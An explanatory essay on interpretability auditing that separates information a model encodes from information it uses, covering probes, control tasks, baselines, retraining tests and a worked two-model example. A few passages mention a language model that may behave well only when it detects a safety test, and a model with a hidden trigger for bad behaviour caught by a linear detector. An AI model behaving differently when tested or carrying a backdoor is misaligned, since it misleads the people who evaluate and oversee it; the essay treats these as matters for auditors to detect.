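# Distinguishing information a model could use from information it actually uses

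## What does it mean for a model to use a piece of information?

A machine-learning model can contain information that has no effect on what it does. For example, the internal numbers of a network that detects disease in X-rays may contain enough information to identify a patient's race, and those of a language model may contain enough to distinguish a safety test from an ordinary request. But either model might produce the same output without that information. People who check models for bias or danger therefore have to distinguish what a model could use from what it does use, and the tests available to them often give conflicting results.

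One study found that neural networks could identify patients' race from chest X-rays with very high accuracy, which radiologists apparently cannot do. It also found that networks trained only to detect disease contained enough information to predict race, and it concluded that these networks were likely to use racial cues in their decisions. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) argues that this conclusion does not follow, because a network can contain information without using it in a diagnosis.

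An auditor of a language model faces the same problem when they find that the model's internal state differs between test prompts and ordinary ones. If the model behaves well only because of that difference, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour with users. If the model does not use the information in that difference, this particular concern does not apply.

### Activations, layers and probes

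A neural network computes its output in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations, and the whole list is the layer's representation of that input. In DenseNet-121, a common image network, the next-to-last layer turns each X-ray into 1,024 numbers. The last layer takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability of disease. Most language models use a design called the transformer, in which each layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers for every word or piece of a word in the text (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

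Some models take tables as input, with columns such as income or postcode. An image model takes pixels, and no single pixel stands for race, so if the model represents race at all, it does so as a pattern across many activations. Here, "feature" means any variable that an auditor asks about, whether it is an input column or a property represented in the activations.

A probe is a small classifier that an auditor trains on a model's activations to predict a feature, without changing the model. To probe the X-ray network for race, the auditor sets aside its last layer and trains a new one to predict race instead of disease from the same 1,024 activations. If the new layer predicts race well for patients outside its training data, race is decodable from those activations.

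Auditors have three kinds of test. In a decoding test, they train a probe or other predictor to recover the feature from the model's activations or outputs. In a retraining test, they train a new model without the feature and measure how much less accurate it is than the original. In an intervention, they change the feature in the input or the activations and record what happens to the output of the same fixed model.

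### Four claims that are easy to run together

The tests can disagree without any of them being wrong, since they bear on different claims. About the X-ray model, someone might claim any of the following:

- Race is present in the input: X-rays differ statistically between racial groups.
- Race is decodable from the activations: a probe can recover it from some layer.
- Race is useful for the task: a good model could detect disease better with the information than without it.
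- The model uses race: the output of this particular model depends on it.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, draws almost the same distinctions for both brains and machines. An internal state can carry information, the information can be useful for the system's goals, it can be in a usable format, and the system can actually use it, meaning that the information has a causal role. In its example of a rat looking for food in a maze, the texture of the walls might be easy to decode from the rat's neural activity but no help in finding the food. The output of the retina contains the identity of the objects in view, which the animal needs, but it takes much more processing before a simple decoder could read it.

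This question mattered in neuroscience before anyone audited neural networks. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) warns that decoding information from a brain region shows only that the information is present there, and that calling it a representation also claims that other regions read it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a case from human vision, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it.

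*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) gives two examples showing that a layer can carry information that a probe cannot decode, and that a probe can decode information that the model does not use. In the first, the input contains a number M, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a layer keeps only M². The layer still carries the size of M but not its sign, so any function of M² gives the same result for M and −M. A probe trained to predict M with the least squared error therefore predicts zero every time, and its average error is 1, the same as if it had no information about M. A probe for the size of M would make no errors, so whether information is "decodable" depends on what the probe has to predict. In the second example, a layer holds two independent numbers, M and Z, and the model outputs the sign of Z. A probe can read M from the layer without error, but changing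 M never changes the output.

Trained networks show the same separation. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on vision transformers that count objects. These networks keep a list of activations, called a token, for each patch of the image. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens that lay on objects, but replacing those tokens with tokens from another run had no effect on the prediction. The original object tokens probably held what Barez and colleagues call leftover information, which earlier steps needed and later steps never access. In the middle layers, replacing the object tokens changed predictions, although probes recovered little about the count from them.

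The middle-layer result is relevant to Glocker and colleagues' view that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient for use, which is too strong. It may hold for an ideal probe, but a real probe can fail because it is too simple or was trained on too few examples, so its failure does not rule out that the model uses the information.

A model may also not use information that would help it predict. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) observes that many different models may predict almost equally well while relying on different variables. Knowing that a feature would help the best possible model therefore doesn't tell us whether a particular model relies on it. For the same reason, the paper points out that comparing a model with one retrained without a variable does not measure how much either model relies on that variable. A model can even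 rely on a feature in a way that makes its predictions worse. If it treats a sign of low risk as a sign of high risk, scrambling that feature will improve its accuracy.

### A definition of use

A model uses a feature, over a stated range of cases, if changing the feature in at least some of those cases would change the model's output, the model itself remaining fixed. Reliance is the size of that change. Philosophers call the relation counterfactual dependence, and Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces it to David Hume and to David Lewis, who in 1973 gave it a formal statement: one event depends on another if it would have happened had the other happened, and would not have happened otherwise. Su and Zhang write it in the notation of causal inference. A classifier f with input O uses M if

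P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(f(O) | do(M = m₂))

for at least one pair of values m₁ and m₂, where "do" marks a value that someone sets, as opposed to one that someone merely observes. The distinction matters in practice. In CheXpert, one of the X-ray collections that Glocker and colleagues studied, Black patients are on average five to eight years younger than White and Asian patients. A model that responded to age and to nothing else could still give different average outputs for the different groups.

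The definition should include the range of cases because a model may use a feature in some cases and not in others. A credit model might read the applicant's age only when the income field is empty. That model uses age over the set of all applications, but not over the subset with income filled in. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, similarly defines use relative to a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are. *Representation in large language models* (2025) raises the objection that tying representation to a task makes the account less general and less able to explain. This is a reasonable objection to a general theory of what language models represent, but the loss seems small for an audit. The deployment already determines which cases matter, and saying "the model uses age" without stating the range encourages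 people to extend the result to cases that nobody tested.

Harding's definition is also narrower because it counts information as used only if reducing it makes the output worse by the task's own measure. The definition here counts any change in the output, which better suits questions about protected attributes (characteristics such as race or sex that law or ethics restricts as a basis for decisions). Suppose that changing the recorded race of two equally creditworthy applicants switches which of them gets the loan. The lender's accuracy stays the same, but the applicants could reasonably say that the model used race.

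A definition of use also has to specify how far downstream a change must travel. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived without it. Similarly, a feature can change middle-layer activations that matter to the output, even though the output is the same whatever the feature's value. Baker and colleagues would probably count this as actual use, because they look for causal effects on downstream processes, including memory. It is not use under the definition here, so an auditor who cares about several outputs, such as a chat model's next reply and its later ones, has to name them all.

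### Proxies and redundant copies

In 2012 the American retailer Target drew criticism for predicting from customers' shopping histories who was pregnant and marketing baby products to them. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes three variations on this case. In the first, a retailer takes pregnancy status directly from its pharmacy's records, which is plainly use. In the second, it picks out customers whose recent purchases indicate pregnancy. In the third, it chooses customers by purchases unrelated to pregnancy, although it could have worked out who was pregnant.

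The retailer that relies on purchases that suggest pregnancy is the hard case. Its model takes only a proxy as input, meaning a feature correlated with the one at issue, so editing a customer's pregnancy record would not change the output. The definition above correctly implies that the model uses the purchases but not the pregnancy record, though a regulator may find that answer useless.

One solution is to consider a change in the world instead of a change in the input. Had the customer not been pregnant, she would have bought other things and received other advertisements. Su and Zhang's definition allows for this, since their M is a state of the world that the input reflects. However, the auditor needs to know how pregnancy affects shopping. Datta and colleagues instead look inside the program. They define proxy use as an intermediate computation whose result is strongly associated with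 the protected information and causally influences the output, and they grade both the association and the influence from 0 to 1. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) applies the same definition to protected classes.

A retailer that targets pregnant customers could hide this from anyone who only compares outcomes. It could also send baby advertisements to people who are not pregnant and never look at its advertising, so that receiving the advertisements is no longer correlated with pregnancy across all customers. Looking inside the model would still reveal the step that picks out pregnant customers. The definition does not settle which proxies are acceptable. Income may be a proxy for a person's health, but it is also directly relevant to whether that person can repay a loan, and Datta and colleagues leave such judgements to people. The safest wording is that the model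 uses purchase history, which is a proxy for pregnancy.

Redundancy causes the opposite problem, where a careless test misses a feature that the model uses. Mueller illustrates this with another of Hall's examples. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle still breaks if only one rock is removed, so neither rock seems to matter when they are tested one at a time.

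Suppose a fraud detector holds two copies of the same warning signal and raises an alarm if either copy is on. When both are on, switching off either copy alone leaves the alarm sounding, but switching off both stops it, so the detector does use the signal. The definition concerns the feature, not any one place that stores it, so a fair test has to change every copy together. Mueller also recommends running the test in the other direction, here by starting with both copies off and turning one on, which sets off the alarm. How often large networks contain exact duplicates is uncertain. In 2024, Mueller knew of backup components in language models that take over when the main one fails, but of no confirmed case in which two fully sufficient causes act at the same time. Mueller thinks the contributions more often add up, so that changing one shows part of the effect.

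### The two-model example

A pair of very simple models makes it possible to check each kind of test against a known answer. There are two input features, X1 and X2. Each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The outcome is

Y = X1 + ε,

where ε is random noise, independent of both features, with mean 0 and variance σ². Model A outputs X1. Model B outputs the average, (X1 + X2)/2.

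Model A's error is simply ε, so its mean squared error is σ². Model B's error is

Y − (X1 + X2)/2 = ε + (X1 − X2)/2.

The variance of X1 − X2 is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. Halving the difference divides its variance by four, which gives 0.05. Because the noise is independent of both features, model B's mean squared error is the sum of the two variances, σ² + 0.05. If the noise has variance 1, that is 1.05, against 1.00 for model A. The two models' outputs have a correlation of about 0.97, and for most purposes a buyer would have little reason to prefer one to the other. Fisher and colleagues call a set of models that perform almost equally well a Rashomon set.

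Model A nevertheless does not use X2. If X2 rises by one unit while X1 stays fixed, model A's output does not change. Model B's output rises by half a unit, so B does use X2, although both models receive it as input. X2 is also not useful to a model that already has X1, because Y depends on X2 only through its correlation with X1. Model B therefore relies on a feature that the best model would not use, and its error is 0.05 higher as a result. Later sections apply decoding, retraining and intervention to both models.

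## What does it show when a probe can read the information out?

Decoding is the easiest of the three kinds of test to run, because it needs only a model's activations and labelled examples. A successful probe shows that a certain kind of classifier can predict the feature from those activations. It takes several further comparisons to learn how much of that success comes from the model, and none of them shows that the model uses the feature.

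### Training a probe

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model's activations contain the tense of a sentence. The auditor runs several thousand sentences through the model and saves the activations at one layer. Since there is a separate list for every token (a word or piece of a word), the auditor averages the lists or keeps only the last one, which leaves one list, h, per sentence. The auditor then labels each sentence as past or present. A linear probe computes

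p(past) = σ(w · h + b),

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the predictions fit the labels as well as possible. A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

Finally, the auditor tests the probe on sentences outside its training data. If the same verbs appear in the training and test sets, the probe can succeed by memorising individual verbs. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) therefore uses different verbs in each set. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes further by leaving entire types of scenario out of training. The result is an accuracy or an AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random past-tense sentence above a random present-tense one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance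 and 1 is a perfect ranking.

### Usable information

A high score is hard to interpret because a strong probe may compute the answer itself rather than read it out. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves everything about the input. Language models' activations meet that condition. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different texts produce different activations, in untrained models as well as trained ones, and their algorithm reconstructs the exact text from the activations.

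A layer also can't hold more information about tense than the input sentence does, because it computes its activations from that sentence. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that computing on data cannot add information about anything else. If the model also loses no information, every layer holds the same amount of information about tense, whether tense is easy or hard to read out there.

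Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, avoid this problem by counting only the information that a restricted set of predictors can extract. An encrypted message contains the sender's plans in full, for example, but it is no help to a reader who cannot break the code. Let R be the activations, F the feature, and V the set of predictors that the auditor allows, such as all linear probes. A predictor g takes activations r and gives a probability to each value of F. The remaining uncertainty about F is the lowest average surprise that any allowed predictor can achieve:

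H_V(F | R) = inf over g in V of E[−log g[r](F)].

H_V(F | ∅) is the same quantity when the predictor does not see the activations. The V-information is the difference between them:

I_V(R → F) = H_V(F | ∅) − H_V(F | R).

If half the sentences are in the past tense, the best guess without the activations gives each tense a probability of 0.5, and the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the best linear probe gives the correct tense a probability of 0.9 every time, the remaining uncertainty is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, so the activations hold about 0.85 bits of linearly usable information about tense.

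When V includes every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information and the data-processing inequality applies. With a smaller V, the inequality does not apply, so a later layer can hold more usable information than the input, much as decrypting a message makes it more useful to a reader. By contrast, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

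A probe result is incomplete unless it specifies the set of predictors the probe was chosen from, and choosing that set takes judgement. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that if the probe can be any function, success may reflect only the probe's power, but that linear probes miss some real structure, including parts of syntax. For a question about use, a sensible choice is a set of predictors that resembles what the layers after the probed one can compute, because success then shows that the model could use the information.

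### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as noun and verb. They then created a control task by giving each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

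| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large MLP could have reached nearly the same accuracy by memorising. This does not prove that it did. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

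The method soon met objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) observes that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag. The ideal solution is therefore simply to memorise the tags, and the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) obtained labels by prompting the model, and this method scored 74.48% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone.

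Two alternatives treat the probe's complexity as part of the result. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly the activations and a probe together can encode the labels, which penalises probes that need many parameters or examples. *Pareto Probing* (2020) reports both accuracy and complexity, because a researcher can game either one alone.

Control tasks remain useful when they test for the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting a state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes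 beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), an MLP probe for an object's colour had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time across six models. Control probes did so 88% to 99% of the time, so the paper rejected all six results.

### Information that training gave no reason to use

Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the model needed the information. Ravichander and colleagues tested this with models that decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. From a large collection of sentence pairs, they selected about 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help a model choose an answer. They trained one set of models on these pairs and another on an ordinary sample of the same size, then probed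 both for tense.

Probes did almost equally well after either kind of training. For one type of network, they reached 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, where guessing gives 50%. The results were similar when the researchers held constant whether the subject or the object was singular.

Most of the information about tense came from pretrained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represented words at the start of training. When the researchers started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy on models trained on the full task fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, models trained only on the past tense encoded tense about as well as the others. In another test, networks judged whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant "c" into half the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" with accuracy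 well above chance, although less well in smaller networks.

These experiments show that a feature can become decodable even when training does not reward the model for encoding it. They are weaker evidence that the models did not use tense, because nobody changed the tense of a sentence to see whether the output changed, and a model can respond to a feature that never varied in its training data. Later interventions gave more direct evidence that a decodable feature can go unused. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), for instance, removing two decodable features had almost no effect on behaviour.

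### Baselines

A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison, and chance is usually the wrong one. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probes a language model for which of ten emotions a text describes, and reports several baselines on the same test data:

| What the classifier learned from | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 10.0 |
| Activations with shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Word frequencies in the text | 54.6 |
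| The model's initial embeddings | 54.5 |
| Activations at layer 11 | 63.6 |

The probe's accuracy is almost 54 points above chance but only nine above what word frequencies achieve. The shuffled labels test whether that accuracy depends on the link between activations and labels, not just on how common each label is or how the researchers fitted the probe. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control, they do not measure the probe's capacity to memorise, because shuffled labels follow no pattern that could carry over to new cases.

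Comparing probe results from a trained model with those from untrained networks shows what training contributed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper probed BERT, a widely studied language model, for whether film reviews were positive, and repeated the analysis on 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat chance, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. When the paper probed for parts of speech, only the middle layers gave results that were distinguishable from those of the random copies.

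In another model, a linear probe predicted the coordinates of places from the embeddings of their names, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was statistically clear.

If k of B untrained networks do at least as well as the trained one when probed, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1), so 20 untrained networks are enough for a result below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained one. An auditor who probes an X-ray network for race needs the same comparison. But a trained network that does not do significantly better than untrained ones may still contain the information and use it, because the information may already have been easy to read from the input.

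Papers since 2025 recommend using more than one baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests comparing against partly trained networks and networks with only some layers randomised, and including a measure of uncertainty. Barez and colleagues recommend using control tasks and the simplest adequate probe, reporting results for all layers, and repeating the experiment across random seeds and data splits. They also recommend an intervention before claiming that the model uses the information. When the labels come from two different collections of text, *Excess Separability* (2026) also requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that uses only surface differences between them. This matters for probes that separate test prompts from ordinary ones, because the two kinds of prompt may differ in format.

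### Probes that detect a correlated feature

A probe can pass these checks and still respond partly to something else. Klein (2026) gives an example in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be the feature of interest and N a correlated feature, each either 0 or 1. A probe that outputs T and a probe that outputs T + 0.5N both rank every case with T = 1 above every case with T = 0, so both have a perfect AUROC. But if N changes while T stays fixed, only the second probe's output changes.

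Klein measured this effect with probes trained to distinguish surgeons from nurses in short biographies. In the training data, 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women. On one language model, 65 probes were statistically as accurate as the best, which had an AUROC of 0.998. Klein then changed only the person's gender in the text, which moved the score by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores, depending on the probe.

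The cause was mainly the probes' training data, since most of the effect disappeared when gender and occupation were uncorrelated in that data. If balanced data aren't available, an auditor can choose the probe that does best on female surgeons and male nurses. Choosing probes this way reduced the average shift from 22% to 13% with almost no loss of accuracy. Klein recommends naming the plausible correlated features and reporting how much the probe's score depends on each.

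### Decoding X2 from models A and B

The two-model example shows why even a sound decoding result does not establish use. Suppose an auditor tries to predict X2 from each model's output. Model A outputs X1, which has a correlation of 0.9 with X2, so R² is 0.9² = 0.81. Model B outputs (X1 + X2)/2. The covariance of that output with X2 is (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.95, and its variance is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9)/4 = 0.95. Therefore

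R² = 0.95² / (0.95 × 1) = 0.95.

X2 can be decoded from both outputs, although only model B uses it. These figures are also amounts of V-information. Xu and colleagues show that for linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian error, V-information is R² times the feature's variance, which is 1 here.

The usual baselines do not distinguish the two models. With enough data, a probe trained on shuffled labels has an R² near zero for both. An untrained model of the same form outputs w₁X1 + w₂X2 with random weights. If the weights come from a standard normal distribution, its output predicts X2 at least as well as model A's about 66% of the time, and at least as well as model B's about 36% of the time. Neither model clearly beats the untrained baseline, even though B uses X2.

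Model B's higher score doesn't prove that it uses X2 either. If the correlation between X1 and X2 were 0.98, model A's output would predict X2 with an R² of 0.96, even though A doesn't use X2.

Holding X1 fixed does distinguish the two models. Once the auditor knows X1, model A's output adds no information about X2, but the auditor can calculate X2 exactly from model B's output, by doubling it and subtracting X1. This works because the auditor is decoding the final output and knows every other input. The same result in a middle layer would not show whether later layers use the information.

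Decoding is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a language model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. A simple linear detector identified when the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Such a detector can work whether or not the model uses the direction it monitors.

### When a probe fails

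Researchers disagree about how much a failed probe shows. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, while *Excess Separability* describes a negative result as weak evidence that the information is absent. The strength of the evidence depends largely on which predictors and activations the test covered.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) contains a clear case of a probe that was too weak. Its probes predicted the final multiple-choice answer of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from its activations while it was still working. A linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, barely better than a control with random labels, at 28.24%. An attention probe, which can combine activations from many tokens, reached 87.98%. Someone who had tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the activations contained almost nothing about the answer.

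A stronger probe can also support a negative result. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) tests whether models that process speech retain information about how someone speaks, as opposed to the words. Across 19 layers, an MLP probe's accuracy ranged from 4.1 points lower to 0.4 points higher than a linear probe's. A nonlinear encoding therefore probably doesn't explain weak results from the linear probe, though a larger probe with more data might still find one.

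A direction can affect a model's behaviour even when every probe researchers try fails to recover the answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* studied directions that make a model perform a task when added to its activations. In ten of 72 combinations of model and task, steering with the direction worked, but linear readouts could not recover the answer. An MLP probe recovered it in five of these, but no decoder the researchers tried did so in the other five.

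Even an ideal probe can miss a feature that the model uses. Suppose a model receives the results of two fair coin tosses and outputs whether they match. The output by itself contains no information about the first coin, since a match is equally likely after heads or tails. Yet turning over the first coin changes the output every time. A probe would need the second coin's result as well as the output to detect this dependence.

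A failed probe is better evidence that the model doesn't use a feature when the probe covers all the activations through which the feature could reach the output, stronger probes also fail, and the same method can find a comparable feature known to be there. The last layer of the X-ray network is a good place to test this, because the disease score is a weighted sum of its 1,024 activations. If no linear probe can distinguish two racial groups there at all, even with unlimited data, then every activation has the same average in both groups, and so does the disease score before the network converts it into a probability. But race could still raise the score for older patients and lower it for younger ones, with the two effects cancelling out in the average.

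## What does it show when a model is retrained without the information?

The accuracy lost when a model is retrained without a feature measures how much that feature improves predictions beyond what the other features provide, for a given learning method. It doesn't show whether the audited model uses the feature, because the auditor never changes that model's inputs or activations.

### Leaving a feature out

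The simplest version of the test is LOCO, short for "leave one covariate out", where a covariate is an input feature. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, set out the procedure:

1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. Train a model, μ, on the first half.
3. Delete feature j from the first half and train a second model, μ₋ⱼ, by the same method.
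4. For each case in the second half, calculate the excess error, Δⱼ = |Y − μ₋ⱼ(X)| − |Y − μ(X)|.

Δⱼ is positive wherever the model without the feature did worse. Neither model saw the second half during training, so standard statistical methods apply to these values. If the second half has m cases and the excess errors have standard deviation s, an approximate 95% confidence interval for their mean is the observed average plus or minus 1.96 × s/√m. For the median, the auditor can use a sign test, which is valid for any sample size and makes almost no assumptions about the data.

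Lei and colleagues tested LOCO on simulated data with 200 cases and 500 features, of which only five affected the outcome. They used the lasso, a linear method that gives most features a weight of zero. It kept 17 features, the five real ones and 12 irrelevant ones. The intervals for the median excess error were well above zero for the five real features and close to zero for the other 12, so LOCO identified the features that helped prediction. But the original lasso model also used the 12 irrelevant features, since each had a nonzero weight and changing the feature's value would have changed the output.

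LOCO's confidence intervals describe the two particular models the auditor trained. Those models may differ in more than one feature. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) points out that a method that selects its own features may choose a quite different set when one is unavailable.

### Shuffling a feature and relearning

Deleting a column also gives the learning method fewer features to work with, which can affect the comparison. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, describe an alternative that they had used in 2016. The auditor keeps the column but shuffles its values across the training cases, so that it no longer carries information about the outcome, and then trains a new model, f_π, on the shuffled data. The importance of the feature is

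Σ [L(yᵢ, f_π(xᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))],

where L is the loss, meaning the penalty for a wrong prediction, and f is the model trained on the original data.

Since both models have the same number of inputs, their predictions are easier to compare statistically. Mentch and Hooker's earlier work made this comparison for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and tested whether the two forests' predictions differed by more than chance would explain. Retraining also avoids a problem with shuffling a feature in a fixed model, where the shuffled data may contain combinations of values that were absent from the training data.

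Both procedures can make redundant features appear unimportant, because a model retrained without one feature can rely on another that carries similar information. Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect. They think the most reliable way to detect it is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then retrain.

### The population version

Williamson and colleagues developed a version of LOCO that concerns the whole population from which the data come. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) gives the quantity as

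ψⱼ = E[L(μ₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ), Y) − L(μ(X), Y)].

Here μ and μ₋ⱼ are the best possible predictors with and without feature j, rather than two particular trained models, and X₋ⱼ is all the other features. With squared error, dividing ψⱼ by the variance of Y gives the fall in R².

An auditor has to estimate both predictors from data, which adds uncertainty. According to *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance* (2024), Williamson and colleagues calculated this uncertainty with the efficient influence function, which describes how much each observation affects the estimate. Their confidence interval is for the population value ψⱼ, whereas LOCO's is for the difference between two trained models. The interval for ψⱼ is trustworthy only if the trained models approximate the best predictors well.

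### Retraining models A and B

In the two-model example, Y = X1 + ε, the correlation between X1 and X2 is 0.9, model A outputs X1, and model B outputs the average of X1 and X2. Suppose the auditor has unlimited data and fits linear models by least squares. The best model is X1, with an error of σ², whether or not X2 is available. Without X1, the best model is 0.9 × X2, and the error rises by the variance of X1 − 0.9X2, which is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

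| Feature removed | Error after refitting | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| X2 | σ² | 0 |
| X1 | σ² + 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Both | σ² + 1 | 1 |

Shuffling a column and retraining lowers R² by the same amount as removing the column and retraining, because with unlimited data the new model gives the shuffled column a weight of zero. If the noise has variance 1, retraining without X1 lowers the population R² from 0.5 to 0.405. Removing both features lowers it by over five times the sum of the two separate drops. This is the compensation effect, in which a retrained model makes up for a missing feature by using the other one.

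These results are the same whether the auditor is examining model A or model B, because the calculation uses neither model. They correctly show that a good model doesn't need X2, but model B uses it anyway. Conversely, a model that output 0.9 × X2 wouldn't use X1 at all, but the test would still show that removing X1 increases the error by 0.19.

Comparing the refitted model with the audited one would not fix this. The model refitted without X2 would have the same error as model A and 0.05 less error than model B. But B's higher error only shows that B is not the best possible model. A model that output about 1.22 × X1 would have the same error as B, although it doesn't use X2.

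Fisher and colleagues call the result of such a comparison "algorithm reliance", because the two models share a learning algorithm. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, recommend against refitting when interpreting a given model, partly because the answer depends on how the analyst fits the additional models. They also say refitting understates the importance of correlated features, which they consider a serious fault.

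Retraining can answer some practical questions. If a lender removes race from its data and the retrained model is just as accurate, the lender has good evidence that it doesn't need the race column. But the original model may still depend on that column, and the new one may use proxies for race instead.

### Retraining on images with pixels removed

Removing information from an image means deleting pixels rather than a column of data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a retraining test for images called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It evaluates attribution methods, which score each pixel by its supposed importance to a model's decision. If a method identifies the right pixels, deleting them should make the images harder to classify.

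The researchers ranked the pixels in every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked ones with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. They replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. The tests covered 18 ways of ranking pixels and three image collections.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a network trained on intact images was right 76.68% of the time. When researchers replaced a random 90% of pixels, retrained networks still reached 63.53%, but a network that had not been retrained fell to 0.5%. The remaining pixels therefore contained much more usable information than the original network could extract from them. The fall to 0.5% doesn't cleanly measure how much that network relied on the missing pixels, because the altered images were unlike anything in its training.

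Three common attribution methods did no better than a random ranking, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine scores from several noisy copies of each image, did much better than random.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the attribution method was meant to explain the original network's decisions, not the retrained network's. They argued that if accuracy drops after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may have been uninformative, or other pixels may contain the same information. To detect redundancy, they recommended deleting progressively more pixels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

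"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" uses artificial data to test whether retraining matters. Four of the 16 features were informative, and the worst possible ranking put the 12 uninformative ones first. When features were removed in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 uninformative features were gone. This supports ROAR as a test of which features are informative. It gives weaker support for ROAR as a test of which features the original network used, because a network can ignore informative pixels, just as a model that outputs 0.9 × X2 ignores X1.

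### Cues from the pattern of deletion

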